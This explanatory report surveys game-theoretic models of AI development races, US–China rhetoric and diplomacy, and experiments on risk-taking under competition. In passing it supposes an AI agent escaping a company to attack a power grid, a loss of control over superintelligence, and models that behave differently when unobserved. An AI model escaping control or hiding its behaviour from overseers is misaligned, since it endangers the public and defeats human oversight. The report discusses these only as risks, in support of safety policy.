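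More competitors don't always mean more danger. Mattias Polborn, one of the three researchers, had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further players make everyone less reckless. All players end up at the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and only the most reckless player determines whether a given level can last. The results probably differ because another rival reduces each player's chance of the prize without reducing what it stands to lose. So the effect of adding a firm depends on how the disaster happens, and nobody yet knows which description fits AGI better.

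### Whether a worse disaster would deter anyone

In the simple illustration, a worse disaster makes competitors more cautious, but the harm grows faster than their caution. If a disaster costs each firm ten times the value of the prize, two firms cut their speed shares from 20% to about 4%, yet each firm's expected loss from disaster rises from 0.20V to about 0.43V.

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even this limited deterrence can vanish. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the second to deploy gets almost nothing. Economists usually find that uncertainty makes it worth delaying an irreversible investment, since waiting may reveal that it would have failed. But waiting gives no protection in this model, because the rival's failure would ruin both players.

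In this argument, going first brings a benefit L, going second brings a benefit F, and both players face the same expected loss, C, from catastrophe. A player deploys as soon as L − C is larger than F − C. Because C is the same on both sides, a worse catastrophe does not change the decision. Tan calls the conditions in which L − C is below zero but still better than F − C the "suicide region", where rational players deploy something they expect to harm them. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. On this view, even a serious accident short of extinction would not stop the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

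This depends on expecting the rival to deploy anyway and holding back to make no difference to the danger. If one player's restraint led the other to hold back too, the second player would no longer face the same C, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan accepts that the model describes a race already under way, with a rival that speeds up by default.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which restraint can lower the risk of disaster. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances in the background at a constant speed g, which is below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge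 does.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, expressed as a single rate, compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. This cutoff is the extra profit growth they get when both race instead of pacing, after allowing for the damage they do each other.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. This cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets from its own racing when its rival will race whatever it does.
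- Between the two, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects of the other.

In one of their numerical examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, and the danger is 0.9. Two firms that start level each get 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace permanently and about 0.34 if both race, so both would rather pace. But a firm with a small lead over a rival determined to race gets 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. That tiny difference is enough to keep the race going.

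Danger does deter firms from racing in this model, because a leader that slows down makes the world safer until its rival catches up. Faster progress in safety and greater patience also favour pacing. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader races even if it would have paced from an earlier start, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing too much growth and being exposed to disaster for too long.

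Below the lower cutoff, the firms have no dilemma because both earn more by racing than by pacing. They could then be content with a race that was bad for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, but note that firms that also cared about losses to society would find it easier to pace.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Competing developers have reason to go too fast both because they want to beat one another to the prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026) tries to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's scenario, three labs go through a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe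 at any lab would destroy what all of them stand to gain.

Gan asks how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. An industry following one common rule would accept the delay if it cut the total risk over the whole period by 0.25 percentage points, which matches the ordinary loss from waiting a month for a reward. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds, so it needs a cut of 0.75 points. Once the labs also compete for a prize, each needs a cut of 8.3 points, about 33 times as much as the common rule requires.

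| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

This can happen even if the winner does not take the whole prize. In the model, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level. If the contest were half as sensitive to a head start, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

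These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at that speed. The contest was therefore bound to account for most of the gap between 0.25 and 8.3. Its share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes about 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it second, after making each lab count all the danger it adds, closes only about 39%. The average is 65%, or 44% in a version where the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much relative weight to every advantage of speed, including its chance of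 the prize.

Some of the practical results depend less on those exact shares. If one lab adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the others slow down only partly, so the industry gets much less safety than if the rule bound everyone. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also loses some of its effect. When Gan makes every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, the labs respond by putting 75% into capability research instead of 50%. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, whereas a common rule on speed could have cut it to 4%.

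Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more labs make the race more dangerous, but the two models add labs differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool of resources among the labs, while Gan's new labs bring their own compute. Gan's main version also assumes that a new lab adds no danger merely by existing. In a version where it does, each lab may become more cautious as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

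### What competitors know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can be harmful, while Hassabis and Amodei seemed to need more of it before they could slow down. Both can be right because they are talking about different information. Learning how strong a rival is can reveal that the race is close, but learning that a rival has slowed down can make it safe to do the same.

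In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study the second kind. Two firms advance until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Disaster can strike only while at least one firm is still advancing. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the danger of the next step outweighs the profit it would bring to a firm whose rival has stopped. Either firm can safely stop there because its rival will notice and have nothing to gain by continuing.

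If the news travels slowly, the first firm to stop loses business to a rival that is still improving, and remains exposed to the disaster that the rival may cause. Below a certain speed of detection, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, and disaster is then eventually certain. With faster detection, both firms stop, but they go a little too far because each would like the other to stop first.

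The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Suppose each firm suspects its rival of being a fanatic that will never stop. With little trust, two rational firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never. With a lot of trust, they are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, better detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that knows it will soon learn of its rival's stop is more willing to wait for it. If both wait, they miss an early stop that would otherwise have been possible, though even faster detection makes it possible again.

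*Cooperating against Catastrophe* deals with a more familiar form of secrecy, the gap between the models a company has released and the better ones it has inside. The gap lets a firm build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, the firms can pace only if the gap is short enough. When the danger is higher, they can pace with a gap of any length, because racing is so risky that even an unseen lead isn't worth having. But racing also remains possible, whatever the length of the gap.

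If every lab in Gan's model published its capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case. Labs usually publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The results are compatible, and they suggest being selective about what to reveal. An inspector could confirm that a company had kept to an agreed pace without revealing how strong its best model was. Rivals would then know that they could slow down without losing ground, but they wouldn't learn that they were only slightly behind.

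### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think the race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical critique, calls this a central belief of those who want to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that two countries deciding whether to build superintelligence face a trust dilemma instead. Each would hold back if it were confident that the other would, and would race only if it expected the other to.

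A trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma differ in what a country gets if it races alone. The trust dilemma below uses Katzke and Futerman's payoffs. Raising only the lone racer's payoff, from 2 to 12, turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 10 each | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 each | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |

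In both games, a country that expects its rival to race should race too, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. In the trust dilemma, a country that expects restraint should hold back, because 10 is better than 2. Mutual restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and no punishment is needed to maintain it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country has a reason to break any promise of restraint, because racing while the other holds back yields 12 instead of 10.

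As Tan summarises a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the research organisation RAND, the race begins as a prisoner's dilemma but becomes a game in which restraint is stable once the risk of misalignment outweighs the advantage of going first. This seems to contradict Tan's finding that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Tan's explanation is that the RAND model covers the decision before a race starts, when each side can still choose to cooperate. If both models are right, the best time for an agreement is before either side is sure that the other is racing.

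Katzke and Futerman start from the assumption, made by supporters of racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, or to steal its results. Losing control of a system able to defeat the world's armies would be a disaster for the country that built it. The few people in charge of the system could also use it to overpower their own democracy. A country that won the race could therefore expect much less than supporters of racing suppose, which is why the lone racer gets only 2.

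Even so, countries would not necessarily hold back by default. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, with a result just as bad for the United States. The United States would then build it. On these numbers, an inspection regime that brought the 20% below 10% would reverse the decision, without either country having to put humanity ahead of itself.

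The argument thus depends on whether inspection can work. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy, conditions under which inspection of other weapons has succeeded. That may be true of a secret military programme, but it is harder to believe of companies that train their most advanced models in the same data centres that serve their customers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raises a different objection in a passage quoted in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He thinks any arms-control agreement would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race, because a country could break out of it too easily and one that fell months behind might never catch up.

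The models of Fudenberg and Koh make this disagreement more precise. Between their two cutoffs, the firms face something very like a trust dilemma. If detection is too slow, a firm that breaks a pacing agreement can gain enough before its rival responds to make cheating worthwhile, and the situation becomes much more like a prisoner's dilemma. The same competitors, with the same technology and fears, can therefore be in either game, depending on how quickly they would detect a breach.

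*Against racing to AGI* adds that, besides having doubtful payoffs, racing makes others more likely to race. A country that starts a crash programme because it expects a rival to start one may prompt the rival to do so.

### What the models take for granted

Most of these models have one finish line, and whoever reaches AGI first gets the prize. If the lead instead changes hands as new AI systems come out, a developer loses much less by being careful or arriving a few months late. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and profits depend on who is ahead at each moment, but firms can still race to disaster. The danger therefore doesn't require a single prize, though having one makes it worse. In all the models, competitors respond to the prize they believe in, whether or not it exists.

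In the models, a disaster also harms everyone, careful or reckless, so staying out of the race offers no protection. Many possible AI accidents are different. If a failure mainly ruins the company that caused it, through lawsuits or lost customers, that company has its own reason to be careful, and its rivals may even gain. If a failure mainly harms people outside the industry, companies may ignore it unless a law makes them pay. The models are therefore a better guide to a global loss of control than to a data breach or a faulty medical chatbot.

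Finally, the models assume that safety slows a team down. Armstrong and colleagues' model subtracts every unit of safety from a team's score, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model safety and speed draw on the same budget. This is plausible for a long delay before release, or for computing power spent on safety research. It is less plausible where the safer product is also the better one, since customers may refuse an AI agent that deletes their files or ignores instructions. Where safety work also makes AI more useful, competition would encourage it. The danger would then be that developers skip precautions that customers cannot see or would not pay for, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when it is not being watched.

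## The view that the race must be won, and whether China is running it

American supporters of racing to AGI usually argue that losing to China might be worse than the dangers of the race. Many of them take those dangers seriously, but they expect China to continue whatever the United States does, so they think the only open question is who will get there first.

### The case for getting there first

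In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the race to AGI must be won. *Against racing to AGI* quotes his prediction that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

In that critique, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning before attacking it. AGI could do most kinds of work, and many AGI systems working together could speed up science and industry. A country could then turn its much larger economy and much better technology into military strength. If AI took over AI research, each model would help to build a better one, and a small lead might grow quickly. The result could be a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough of a lead "to achieve complete world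 domination". The argument also assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that national security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or likely to race.

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly as a safety margin. A country a year ahead, unlike one only a month ahead, could spend six months making its systems safe and still arrive first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his passage on the ability to "cash in" parts of the lead. Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead so that Washington could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

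Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears both AI and the governments that might control it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes him telling the US Senate in 2023 that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies should get ahead by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries, then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperated. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that by December 2026 he was willing to support a pause, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

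The Trump administration is less open to a pause. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. In September 2026, while industry leaders were calling for restraint, Curi and colleagues quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". Bessent and Amodei agree that falling behind is dangerous, but Bessent takes it as a fact that China won't stop, while Amodei leaves open that an agreement could change that.

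They may also have different contests in mind. According to the Action Plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That competition is open-ended, like economic growth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "race" only for a contest with a finish line, in this case a decisive strategic advantage. A delay of a few months matters much less in an open-ended competition than in a race of that kind.

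### What racing would cost the winner

A lead provides a safety margin only if the leader is willing to slow down and use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why this matters using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a "capability frontier", which is how powerful its systems are, and a "safety range", which is how powerful a system it can handle safely. Tests can show when the frontier is about to exceed the safety range, but this helps only if the developer can then stop. A race makes stopping harder, so it makes these tests, which are a large part of today's safety research, less useful.

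A race also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaced it. Supporters of racing can answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their research. If AI ends up doing most of the research, the time available may matter less than how much AI labour goes into safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a fierce race to divert that labour to making models more capable and fending off rivals.

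Even a complete technical solution would leave other dangers, including the coups and preventive attacks that Katzke and Futerman fear. Competition could also lead people to gradually hand control to AI, with each step seeming reasonable at the time. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, which develop slowly however fast the technology moves.

Winning the race may also gain a country less than supporters of racing expect. A country with very advanced AI might be able to dominate one with today's models, but not one that was only a generation behind. The leader would therefore need a wide gap, which is hard to keep because rivals can steal a model or train their own on its answers (distillation). Researchers have proposed a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would let a company hold off the best-resourced state hackers. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum,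 AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three in 2025. A rival that expected to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of this is conclusive, since AI that rapidly improved itself might open a wide gap before anyone could respond. But such rapid improvement would make it harder for the leading country to control its own systems.

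They summarise the argument in a table of payoffs, in which each country gets 3 if both hold back. In the view they oppose, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that a country is no longer better off racing in every case. With these numbers, though, a country still never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 instead of 0. So the case against racing also depends on the claims that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

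Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make both claims, but they do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think no country could be certain of that. Bessent comes close to claiming such certainty about China, so much of the disagreement depends on what China is doing.

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier critique, doubt that a lead would give the United States the bargaining power Aschenbrenner wanted. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on the lead to make safeguards possible, so it also needs a US government that wants a safety regime. But when Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails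 because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Whose race it is, and who uses the argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race between the United States and China began as a largely Western story. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. In his view, the real race is among American companies.

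Some people inside those companies describe it the same way. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race between his employer and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a post that Curi and colleagues quote. One resignation cannot show whether the companies feel more pressure from each other or from China, and they may well feel both. But if the domestic rivalry is stronger, beating China would not end it. The US government could also relieve some of the pressure on its own, with a rule that bound all American developers equally.

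In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave had already distinguished the harms of race talk from those of an actual race, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. Talk can do damage even when nobody is racing, because it makes hurried decisions seem necessary and cooperation seem naive. A real race adds the risks that developers will neglect safety and that the rivalry will end in conflict. Winning could also leave the victor with far too much power. So evidence against a race does not show that race talk is harmless, and if anything it makes the talk harder to excuse.

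The legal scholar Abiri traces one such harm. Since 2022, politicians and companies have used the race with China to argue against regulating AI. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state laws could weaken the economy and national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic, which often argues for regulation, urged the government to remove procedural barriers to rapid deployment.

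The argument is older than the current excitement about AGI. When Mark Zuckerberg prepared for his 2018 Senate testimony about Facebook, his notes included the point that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese competitors. Since a company can evidently use the same argument to protect a social network, the argument's popularity is weak evidence that AGI is near.

Abiri accepts that AI matters for national security, but asks whether deregulation would make the country more secure. It would do so only if a lead gained through speed lasted, rules slowed innovation substantially, and faster development made the country safer. On the first condition, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A lead in test scores can therefore disappear quickly, though such scores are a poor measure of military strength.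 The evidence on the second condition is weaker, because much of the research on whether rules slow innovation concerns environmental regulation, and AI may be different.

China's regulations weaken the simplest version of the argument, which is that a country that regulates AI will lose the race. When Beijing completed its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a proposal to license every service in advance, apparently to help the industry. But it kept security assessments, compulsory filings about algorithms and strict political control of content. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones while following these rules. They might have narrowed it faster without the rules, but regulation did not take them out of the competition.

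### What China is doing

China's government wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The following year Xi told senior officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as Abiri reports. China's ambition therefore predates most American talk about a race to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger as a claim about a race to superintelligence than as one about technological rivalry in general.

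Xi returned to the subject at a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, in April 2025. He called AI a strategic technology, told officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The official summary's headline called for self-reliance, a strong focus on applications, and orderly development. A government with these priorities wants to use AI throughout its economy without depending on foreign suppliers, and neither aim requires reaching AGI first. But the Chinese government does not debate policy in public, and Abiri cautions that outsiders must infer its intentions from speeches and changes in the rules.

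Some Chinese companies have been more open about wanting AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was its goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as a step on the way to superintelligence. These aims closely resemble OpenAI's. Most American warnings imply that the Chinese state has put its resources behind a crash programme, which the companies' statements do not show.

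Judging by private investment, China's AI effort appears much smaller than the American one. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States and about $9 billion in China. These figures are two years old and leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that neither country was behaving as if it were racing to AGI, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. Many leading models were also open-weight, meaning anyone could download them.

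China may be desperate to race even if its investment is low, because American export controls on advanced chips could keep it from buying all the compute it wants. Beijing's behavior when it can get more compute is better evidence of its ambition. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. A government that thought the contest would be over in two or three years would probably have let them buy it. The decision makes more sense if Beijing expects a long competition and wants a chip industry of its own.

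The United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for instance by allowing Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to be sold to China under certain conditions. Allowing sales to the main rival is hard to explain if Bessent is right that nothing else matters.

A Chinese sprint to AGI therefore looks unlikely on this public evidence. But Bessent said only that China would not pause, and the record supports him on that point. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow down in September 2026 and warned against "fear-mongering". If American companies paused, China could catch up without sprinting.

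Whether American developers would keep their lead through a pause depends on how long the pause lasts and how large the lead is. Suppose Chinese developers were eight months behind and kept to their present pace. If American developers paused for two months, they would still be about six months ahead, but if they paused for a year, they would lose the lead. This may overstate the danger, because developers who learn from their rivals' models have less to learn when those models stop improving, and a shortage of compute makes it harder to overtake than to follow. China's refusal to pause is therefore a good argument against a long American pause without an agreement, but a much weaker one against a short delay for safety work or rules that slow development slightly.

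### How race talk could make itself true

China could still start racing because Americans insist that it already is. Something similar happened with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies had little evidence to test his claim, and predicted that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of the missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

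Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was in the lead. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was a handful. The United States still built 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev tried to make up some of the difference in 1962 by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. After that the Soviet Union built intercontinental missiles so quickly that by the early 1970s it had more of them than the United States.

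The Soviet Union built up its missiles partly out of fear of America and partly because its generals and arms manufacturers wanted them. But the mistaken belief that the Soviets were ahead helped to justify an American expansion, which gave Soviet leaders a good reason to catch up. Correcting the mistake did not undo its effects, because by then the programmes had money and supporters of their own.

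The same could happen with AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that starts racing may convince its rival that mutual restraint is impossible and that racing is the only way to avoid being dominated. A Chinese official who believed Trump when he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" would have some reason to plan for a race. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about China comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They think some people who repeat the warnings believe them, while others may be deliberately exaggerating.

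There are already signs of this kind of reaction, though on a smaller scale. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing the development of others, according to Abiri. Xi's demand two years later that China master advanced chips was at least partly a response to American export controls. So far the main result seems to be a drive for self-reliance. If Beijing began pooling its companies' compute in one secret AGI project, that would be much stronger evidence that talk of a race had created one.

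Mistakes about a rival may also be harder to correct than they were in 1961. Satellites could count missile launchers. They can also photograph data centres, but the photographs cannot show how good a model is or whether researchers have found a way to train a better one with the same chips.

### The incident channel

The two governments began to talk about some of these dangers in September 2026. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The talks produced a proposal for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). At the end of Xi's visit, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

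The United States and China announced the talks in separate statements. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement did not use it. The American name therefore does not mean that China has agreed to discuss a race to superintelligence as this report defines it.

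Some of the press compared the channel to the nuclear hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. It could be similarly useful if an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and broke into a power grid in the other, since the victim might take this for a deliberate attack. A quick message could explain that nobody had ordered it, although the other side would have to believe the message. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

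The channel does little about the race. In the formal models, competitors can slow down safely if each would quickly find out that the other was not slowing down. Neither government can learn from news of an accident how fast the other is moving. The planned exchange of testing methods comes closer to addressing the race. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. If each understood the other's tests, they would have a better basis for agreeing on what a model must pass, though neither has promised to hold back a model that fails.

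Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They remained further apart on civilian AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, and within a day analysts were warning that new American restrictions on chips could strain the truce (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

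## Do competing developers take more risk?

The formal models predict that developers who fear losing a race will take fewer precautions. Experimenters can test this by setting up a small race and watching what people do. The AI companies provide evidence from a real race, but nobody can observe how the same companies would have acted without rivals.

### An experiment with a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338. The average age was under 30, and 44% were South African. Each person earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

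In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. The safe choice moved a player one step forward and the unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more points immediately. Players got 2 points each if both chose unsafe development and 1 each if both chose safe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the game lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

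A winner could still suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had made the unsafe choice, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. The table shows the share of unsafe choices from the second round onwards, and what each player could expect to earn if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of unsafe choices | Expected points if both are always safe | Expected points if both are always unsafe |
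|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

When the setback risk is 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the 64% rate of unsafe choices is unsurprising. At 90% they do far worse, yet participants chose unsafe more than half the time. Part of the temptation is that a player could win the whole prize against an always-careful rival by choosing unsafe once in nine rounds, with only a 10% risk of a setback even in the harshest version.

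Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered failed. People did not choose the safe option more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who picked riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose the unsafe option in the race. People made more unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 10%, a condition the researchers added later, but only by about a third of a standard deviation.

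The findings about racing come from a later exploratory analysis. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one. A player who chose unsafe half the time after a safe move would therefore do so about 70% of the time after an unsafe one.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. For example, a player who would choose unsafe 50% of the time when level would do so about 57% of the time when one step behind and about 43% when one step ahead. This result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and was not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the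 estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

Even the effect of the opponent's move was less than half as large, and fell just short of statistical significance, in another analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of recklessness. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

An online or student sample can show that people with no investors and no belief in AGI take more risk when a rival does, but not how strongly a company would respond, because a company has a board, lawyers, a reputation and far more than £2 at stake. The experiment's design is a bigger limitation than its sample. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more risk people take when they have a competitor. The setback also hit only winners, whereas in the models a catastrophe hits everyone,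 including developers who held back.

Earlier evidence came from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers began developing in 2018, in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Teams playing companies generally fell into a race, and they stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. They usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, and deception was common even after they had agreed to slow down.

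These lessons are the recollections of the game's three lead facilitators, collected by an independent interviewer. The designers built the game around a race, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so it is not surprising that the players raced. The gap between what companies told governments and what they did is more informative, because a race does not require such a gap.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

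Cutting safety tests saves an AI company little money compared with what it spends on training. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the kind of testing done by outside non-profits might cost a large developer $25 million a year, about 0.1% of the expected cost of training OpenAI's next major model. People at AI companies suggested that 1% was more realistic once the costs of complexity, staff and delay were included. The estimate assumed that training would cost at least $25 billion, and the share would be higher if training cost less.

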